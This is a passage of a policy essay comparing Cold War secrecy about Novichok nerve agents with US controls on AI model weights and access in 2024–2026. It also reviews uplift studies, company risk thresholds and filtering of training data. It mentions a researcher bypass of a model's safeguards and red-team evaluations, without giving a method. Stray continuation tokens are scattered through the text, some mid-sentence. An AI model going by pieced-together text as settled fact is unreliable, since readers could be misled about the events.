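In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. Russia objected and made its own proposal, which included other chemicals. After Russia dropped one disputed group, the members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The changes took effect in June 2020.

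To list the agents, governments had to describe them publicly. The OPCW had not released the details of Russia's proposal, but the US Commerce Department revealed them when it asked companies whether the additions would affect their business. The OPCW remained cautious about the name, and its official list describes the chemicals without calling them Novichoks.

Countries that hold the newly listed chemicals must now generally declare their facilities and admit inspectors, though laboratories that make very small amounts for research or medicine are exempt. The OPCW also added data on some of the agents to its reference database, which helps laboratories recognise them. By 2022 Kelle could cite guidance for emergency departments and research on confirming that a patient had been exposed. Some of this work began before the listing, so the attack probably prompted it as much as the end of official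 secrecy did.

The listing came too late for some inspections. Former Soviet scientists say they developed the Novichoks at an institute in Shikhany. In April 2018, a month after Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished before the new rules took effect, the new rules would not require it to declare the site. If the agents had been on the list in 1997, inspectors would have had a stronger basis for asking about Shikhany while it was still standing, though Russia might have lied to them.

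The new list was also incomplete. In August 2020, about two and a half months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on it. The general ban still made using the agent illegal. But in April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that gaps in the new entries might let a government develop similar agents outside them. A published list guides inspectors, but a weapons programme can also use it to identify agents they are not looking for.

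### Did secrecy prevent attacks?

The argument for secrecy is that it kept Novichoks from terrorists and poorer governments for decades. There is good evidence that governments withheld the information and that outside scientists lacked it. Almost the only evidence that secrecy prevented attacks is that no terrorist group is known to have used a Novichok.

That fact has other explanations. A group that wanted a nerve agent could choose sarin or VX, whose formulas were already public, and Aum Shinrikyo used both. Making any nerve agent also requires chemists, equipment and ingredients, and is extremely dangerous for those involved. Secrecy about one more family of agents may have made little difference to a group that could not make the older ones.

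Events since 2008 suggest that the structures alone were not enough for other groups to carry out attacks. Mirzayanov published the structures that year, and governments confirmed many of them in 2019. If secrecy had been the main barrier, we might have expected attacks by other groups after either disclosure, but Western governments blamed the Russian state for the best-known attacks, on Skripal and Navalny. This evidence is not conclusive, because the conflicting accounts gave some protection until 2019 and few groups have tried to make nerve agents at all.

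Secrecy about the formula also did not stop the substance itself from leaking. The Guardian reported that a Russian banker and his secretary were murdered in 1995 with a poison that scientists have identified as a product of the Foliant programme. Vladimir Uglev, one of the programme's chemists, said that some of its agents could have reached the wrong hands in the chaos after the Soviet collapse (Inquirer News' *A Cold War poison resurfaces in a quiet English town*). Killers who got the poison this way would need a corrupt insider to supply it, but would not need to know how to make it.

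Secrecy was probably most useful in the 1980s and 1990s, when only a few state laboratories knew the structures and a smaller country's weapons programme might have learned something from them. After 2008 secrecy gave much less protection, but people who had to detect the agents or treat victims still could not get reliable information. Governments could then have shared more in confidence with the OPCW's scientists and laboratories.

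### Are unreleased model weights in the same position?

Only a few institutions hold the weights of the most capable unreleased models, as was true of the Novichok formulas in the 1980s, but the weights may not stay scarce for nearly as long. More than thirty years passed between the start of work on the Novichoks and Mirzayanov's book. The British estimate of July 2026 put the leading open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Competitors can close that gap without a leak by training their own models.

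Leaked weights would also do damage sooner, because they are ready to run, whereas someone who reads a nerve agent's formula still has to make the chemical. However, Mirzayanov could carry the formulas in his head, while someone stealing a large model's weights has to copy an enormous file, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

Keeping weights secret doesn't have to hurt defenders as much as keeping the Novichoks secret did. A toxicologist cannot develop a test for a poison without knowing what it is, but a security team can use a hosted model to find flaws in its own software without seeing the weights. This works only if the developer gives the team access and allows the work it needs to do. Anthropic's limits on cryptanalysis, for example, may block people who are designing replacements for weakened encryption.

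Defenders also need to know what an unreleased model can do, but this may be hard to confirm if only the company can test it. Mirzayanov announced in 1992 that the Novichoks existed, yet in 2013 the OPCW's own scientists still felt unable to say so, because nobody with access to the agents would confirm it. A warning from an AI company's employee could go unconfirmed for the same reason. Outside testers with access to the model could confirm or reject the warning and tell the people who need to prepare, while the company kept the weights private.

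## Export controls and release limits on AI models, 2024 to 2026

Governments could classify the Novichok formulas, but private companies own the weights of the leading AI models. American officials who want to restrict a model must either persuade its developer or find a law that lets them order the restriction. They tried export controls twice between 2024 and 2026, first on weights and then on access to hosted models, and neither attempt lasted more than four months.

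### NTIA's advice to wait

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on models whose weights are widely available. Months later NTIA, an agency within the department, presented three options, according to a teaching exercise by the law professor Nita Farahany. The government could restrict the release of weights, monitor the models and prepare to act later, or accept and promote open release.

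In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring AI models because it found too little evidence either to justify restricting access to their weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about the most capable models and compare it with thresholds for danger. If a model crossed them, the government could restrict access to its weights, among other responses.

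This plan works only if officials notice a danger before somebody publishes the weights. They get some warning, because new capabilities usually appear in closed models first. They also need staff who can test models quickly and a law that lets them act on the results. In 2024, Congress had not passed such a law.

### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a regulation usually known as the Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with exports of AI chips, which it capped for many countries. It also added model weights to the export-control list, under entry 4E091.

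Under this entry, a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model if training it had taken more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total.

A developer can estimate this number before anyone tests the model, so the threshold was easy to apply. But it would have become outdated, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did, because training an equally capable model keeps taking less compute.

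The rule exempted published weights, however much computing power their training had used. BIS explained that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in India, but not to publish them.

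The rule also covered weights that developers abroad had trained on American-controlled chips. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS pointed out that those developers could escape the control by publishing their weights. This gave countries facing limits on American technology a new reason to favour open models.

*The Open Weight Paradox* treats the exemption as a contradiction, which it was if BIS aimed to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone. The exemption makes more sense if BIS mainly wanted to stop rival governments from obtaining the best American models, since the developers of those models were keeping the weights private anyway.

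Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. Lawyers have since described the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review calls it rescinded, as the department's press release did. But in June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, referred to a "non-enforcement policy", and Reddie wrote that BIS was not currently enforcing the entry for weights. BIS never enforced the rule, but the entry was apparently still in the regulations a year after the announcement.

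### The letter of 12 June 2026

The Trump administration at first preferred voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and offered Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews).

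Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration learned of it. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use it.

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a regulation. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). But Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

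Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited the export regulations, which let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. He wrote that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models.

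The second ground applies to a list of countries, but the letter cut off every foreigner in the world, Canadian lawyers as well as Chinese intelligence officers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground, and Harvard Law Review added that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could have replied that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency might sign up through a company in another country.

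### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

To obey the letter while keeping its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know its users' locations and citizenship. The regulations treat anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours.

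R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is too strong for hosted models. Anthropic controlled the servers, so one letter to the company ended all access the same evening, although the department could not use this chokepoint selectively.

The shutdown also affected people the government did not want to weaken. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allied countries lost some of their ability to defend computer networks. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign employees might keep out some researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

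### Was there a danger to control?

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former senior AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the most worrying result, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. If Anthropic's account is right, attackers could get what this bypass offered from other models despite the directive. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

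Officials still had a reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. One gap in the safeguards might have meant there were others. Anthropic has acknowledged that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such bypasses.

The government's earlier conflict with Anthropic makes the department's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A general rule with published technical criteria would have been easier to defend against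 a charge of favouritism.

### Partial exemption and release

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Four days later the department removed the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, almost three weeks after shutting it off. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

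Anthropic had trained an additional safety filter, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests. The company said it stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

The company also made four commitments:

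- It would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented some of these promises as a continuation of existing work and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June had mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so they probably helped.

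HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the government's review of new models was, since Anthropic had taken part and still received the letter. Another company's release raised the same question. On 26 June, it limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export directive. The company told the government about the partners' participation and called the arrangement a short-term step.

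### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so Lutnick's directive depended on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

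BIS's earlier statements support the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In 2016 BIS added that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology behind it, and that potential access is not a release.

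The deemed-export rule is also awkward for the government because it covers source code but not object code. A company in Texas can therefore give a foreign employee a complete working program without making a deemed export, and that employee receives far more than someone who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the reply.

The government has a better argument in the case of distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. The new model has different weights but acquires some of the original's abilities, so heavy use of the original might eventually amount to a transfer of technology.

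Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. Distillation also takes so many questions that the risk of it does not justify requiring a licence for a customer who asks ten a day. Anthropic could limit unusually heavy use without finding out anyone's nationality, although a determined laboratory might spread its questions over many accounts.

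In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both took it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill alone proves little, because Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. But together with BIS's own opinions, it makes the theory behind the June letter look weak.

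A judge might have settled the matter. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 was protected as "informational materials", a category that Congress has exempted from controls under a separate law on economic emergencies.

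Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on these arguments. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Bernstein's encryption case had also ended without a final ruling because the government relaxed its rules first. Any developer that receives a similar letter from the department will have to start the legal argument from the beginning.

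### A model's answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the controlled item is the model's output. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. If a model gives a foreign customer an unpublished method for making a controlled machine part, its answer might therefore be an export, as an engineer's email containing the same method could be.

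This theory avoids the dispute over access, because the user clearly receives the answer. It does not fit the June letter well, since Lutnick named the two models but did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone make. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have focused on chips and weights and largely neglected model outputs.

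A rule restricting a model's answers would be narrower than one restricting access to the model. A foreign student could still use the model for history essays while the developer blocked unpublished details of missile parts. But a developer cannot apply for a licence before each of millions of replies, so it would need automatic filters, which also make mistakes.

The exemption for published information is also hard to apply to a model's answers. An answer that repeats a textbook is outside the regulations. If the model combines facts from many public papers into a method that nobody has written down before, lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. The developer may not know which kind of answer it has sent, because the model does not reliably identify its sources.

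The theory hardly works for open-weight models. When someone in Brazil runs downloaded weights on a computer in Brazil, no American company sends the answer or can stop it. The government would have had to act when the developer published the weights.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 the debate turned to open-weight models. Chinese models such as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, were becoming serious competitors to American hosted models. Some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they wanted to retaliate for the alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". It also described proposals to make companies liable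 for hosting Chinese models.

Nvidia organised an open letter against broad restrictions, and Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. Many of them had money at stake, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models. Their financial interest does not make the letter wrong, but it does make the number of signatories weak evidence that open weights are safe.

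OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its head, Dario Amodei, instead published the statement denying that the company had ever supported a ban. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, summarises Amodei's position as being that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests.

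Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, was unconvinced. The rest of the article's headline reads "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick also pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and so would lose little if regulators made such releases harder.

The criticism has some force because the same test can be much harder to pass for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a model can help with serious cyberattacks, the developer of a hosted version can pass by adding filters and watching for misuse. A developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on filters that any user can remove, so it may be able to pass only by making the model less capable. A rule that treats all models alike could therefore act as a ban on the most capable open-weight models.

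The rule would not necessarily be unfair, because a safety test should show whether the released model is more dangerous. The rule's effect depends on where regulators set the threshold and whether they account for the help attackers can already get from other models. A low threshold would stop useful releases for little benefit, while a test limited to severe and demonstrated dangers might affect very few releases.

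Tech Policy Press takes a similar view, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that the industry campaign went too far if its aim was to exempt these models from rules on reducing risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also reject a simple choice between open and closed models, but they warn that current rules are not equipped for weights that nobody can recall after release.

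Others worried more about who would supply the world's open models. Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. For much the same reason, Hedlin wanted the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Safer American models would give users an alternative but would not remove a dangerous Chinese model from circulation.

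### What a ban would have to cover

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The word "ban" covers several policies that would affect different people.

The simplest release limit would forbid American developers to publish certain weights. There are few such developers and the government knows who they are, so it could probably enforce the rule. But the rule would not apply to Chinese releases, and the courts have not settled whether weights are speech, as Vagle notes.

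The government could also ban American websites and cloud companies from hosting Chinese models. This would make the models less convenient to use, especially the largest, which few people can run at home. People could still download copies from foreign sites or from one another.

A ban on use would affect ordinary businesses more. A bank or hospital would probably obey, because it has auditors and could face large fines, but a criminal would not. Even honest companies might struggle to comply, since developers often build new models by retraining old ones and may not say clearly where the weights came from.

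Export controls are poorly suited to restricting Americans' use of Chinese models, because a Chinese file that an American downloads is an import. The Commerce Department has separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries, and used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But downloaded weights keep working without updates from their maker, while antivirus software soon becomes less useful. Sanctions are also a weak tool, because people can download a free model without paying its developer. A court might also decide that weights are "informational materials", which the sanctions law protects.

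The department can still use export controls to restrict the U.S. chips and cloud services that Chinese developers use to train the next model and that customers use to run the largest ones. Khawam's argument about chokepoints applies to these controls.

In October CNAS, the think tank that published the Aum Shinrikyo study, considered the effects on other countries in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. It treated them as a matter of AI sovereignty, broadly a country's ability to use AI without depending on a foreign supplier. The June directive gave other governments a practical reason to want such independence, because foreign customers lost Fable 5 in one evening. The US government could not have switched off weights that those customers already had on their own machines.

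### China's undecided policy

By late 2026, the Chinese government had not decided whether to restrict open-weight models, the question Webster raises in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 encouraged open-source AI, and open releases have helped Chinese companies win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China. But a national safety framework published the following month listed the misuse of open-source models among the risks.

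Chinese officials have some of the same reasons for caution as American ones. Criminals in China and foreign armies can use a published model. Users can also retrain it to remove political censorship. As Chinese models improve, their developers may earn more by charging for hosted access than by giving the weights away.

The effect of American limits on releasing models depends on whether Beijing lets Chinese companies keep publishing models nearly as good as the best. If it does, a ban on American releases will mostly change which country's models people use. If Beijing stops them, fewer publishers will remain, and an American restriction could keep a new capability scarce for longer.

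### Chips, secret rules and a proposed ban on development

Since 19 November 2026, the newest American export control has required companies to have licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Because the licence applies to the chips, BIS can restrict remote use without claiming that the use itself is an export.

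The rule may considerably affect open-weight models, though it does not mention publication. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. That would delay new Kimi models for all users, including harmless ones, but anyone who had downloaded an old model could keep using it.

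The administration has meanwhile continued to review models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described its new AI framework in October as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Companies seeking encryption licences in the 1990s had similar trouble learning the rules. A secret standard may help officials respond quickly to a new danger, but developers cannot plan to meet it and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

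Some members of Congress want to intervene before a dangerous model exists. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Reason objected that the definition would cover existing models.

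If it worked, a ban on development would avoid the problem of recalling published weights, because nobody would have trained the model. It would also sacrifice much more than a limit on publication, since people would lose hosted access and its benefits. It would bind only developers within reach of American law unless other countries adopted something similar. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

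The main measures and proposals, with what each would restrict, are:

| Measure | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Published weights | Advised monitoring, with no restriction for the time being |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Closed weights above 10^26 training operations, and chips | Rescission announced in May 2025; never enforced |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to two hosted models | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
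| Remote Access Security Act | Remote access to controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026; still pending that June |
| Export rules on technical information | Possibly a model's outputs | No court ruling on whether they apply |
| Proposals on Chinese open-weight models, July 2026 | Hosting and use of published weights | Under discussion that summer |
| Federal AI framework, October 2026 | Release of new models | In use but unpublished |
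| Remote-computing rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Development | Introduced but not law |

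## What an AI model adds to published chemical knowledge

Most proposals to restrict a model assume that it gives people something dangerous they could not easily get elsewhere. Critics reply that a language model learned its chemistry from published text, so banning it would be like banning a chemistry textbook. Libraries do hold a great deal of dangerous information, as the Justice Department found when it looked for bomb-making texts. If a model only repeats that information, its uplift is close to zero and restricting its weights would achieve little.

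But people use a model differently from a textbook. Suppose a pupil wants to grow salt crystals at home. A model can search for the procedure even if the pupil doesn't know which book to open. It can explain the instructions at the pupil's level, for instance by saying what a saturated solution is. If the solution turns cloudy, the pupil can send a photograph and get help correcting the mistake. Some models can also design substances that no book describes.

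A good chemistry teacher can do most of this too, and governments don't ban chemistry teachers. But a teacher has limited time and may become suspicious, while a model on someone's laptop can answer questions all night without anyone else knowing. So even when the facts are public, researchers have to measure how much a model adds by comparing how far people get with and without it.

### Forty thousand candidates in six hours

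The best-known example of a model designing dangerous chemicals predates ChatGPT. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment prompted by a Swiss security conference. Some of the researchers worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose MegaSyn software proposes new drug molecules. The software normally used toxicity data to avoid harmful side effects, but for the experiment the team had it look for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

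AI drug discovery software proposed 40,000 substances, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many molecules that seemed to be new, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The work took a bit of programming, open-source data and less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, so export controls on advanced AI chips would not have prevented it.

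However, proposing a molecule is much easier than making one. The team did not make the substances to check their predicted toxicity, and some may be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. A terrorist group would gain little from a long list of untested candidates when the formulas of sarin and VX are already public. A government with its own weapons chemists might gain more, because it could test the candidates and look for agents missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists.

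MegaSyn was also a specialised program that could propose a molecule but not guide a beginner. A rule written for large language models would probably not cover software like this, while a rule broad enough to cover it would affect ordinary drug research.

### Questions, plans and advice

Language models are better at searching and explaining. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on topics such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience averaged 48 per cent. The best models had overtaken the specialists in chemistry and biology, and in biology they scored about 60 per cent higher. A test that covers many areas favours a model trained on all of them, because people with PhDs specialise.

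The institute also asked how to fix failed experiments, which is closer to what a beginner needs. Chemistry experts averaged 38 per cent on these questions. By 2025 every leading model the institute tested beat the human experts at troubleshooting in chemistry and biology, and the best model scored almost 90 per cent higher than they did. Other models marked the answers, and the institute is still working on how to check their marking.

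There is also some evidence that models can make expert knowledge usable for beginners. In one of the institute's biology studies, non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have.

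*Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on a study by Zhang and colleagues, shows why the starting rate matters. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks, but their accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. Twelve more correct answers in every hundred would still matter if many people were trying something dangerous.

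All these participants were writing answers or plans, but making a substance also takes tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that in biology, a lack of skill is often a bigger barrier for an untrained person than a lack of knowledge.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

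Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people with practical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

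Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks representing the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial tested the models with the companies' safety filters off.

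The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

AI may have provided a smaller benefit. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and healthy, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through most procedures. Combining the results across all tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with AI) to 2.62.

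The participants' records help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in another task they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph for advice.

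Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, says the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. Experts had expected a large effect, forecasting success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The trial is decent evidence against a huge benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

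The trial concerned biology, and developers have since released more capable models. It is hard to say whether the benefit would be greater in chemistry. Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that trained people can follow written instructions more easily in chemistry than in biology, so good written advice might help more with chemistry. But existing publications might leave a model with less to add.

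### The risk levels companies assign

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a test that bears on the textbook objection. Specialists in chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search", and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

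The chemistry experts disagreed widely. Two scored the model's help 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third scored it 0, in effect agreeing with the textbook objection. The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning the model's advice saves an expert meaningful time.

Reviewers also found serious mistakes, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model's plans were optimistic, and it corrected them when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. The model's value for correcting mistakes therefore depends partly on the user's knowledge, and a novice may get less from it than a trained chemist does.

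Anthropic sorts models by two thresholds that cover chemical and biological weapons together:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results | Treated as having this ability, as a precaution |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon with potentially catastrophic results | Not reached |

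Anthropic gave its previous model, Mythos 5, the same classifications in June, but called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In 2025, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach, treating its ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and chemistry.

These levels are more useful for deciding how carefully to protect a model than for measuring uplift. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed the one for novel weapons in August. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model, and called for new and independent tests.

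The chemistry evidence is particularly thin. All the automated weapons tests in the September system card concerned biology, so a model could reach either threshold without being especially helpful in chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) begins to fill this gap with a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with advice from US government experts. The benchmark tests whether models give help that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, and where their safeguards fall short. It can compare models cheaply, but it can't show whether a person using one would succeed in a laboratory.

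### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

If a model's knowledge comes from its training text, a developer can try to remove the dangerous parts of that text before training. This restricts the information in the model without banning any publication or prosecuting its readers.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of removing text related to biological weapons from training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either filtered or unfiltered text. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In another version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the data for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.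 Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In one version of the test, which did not let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

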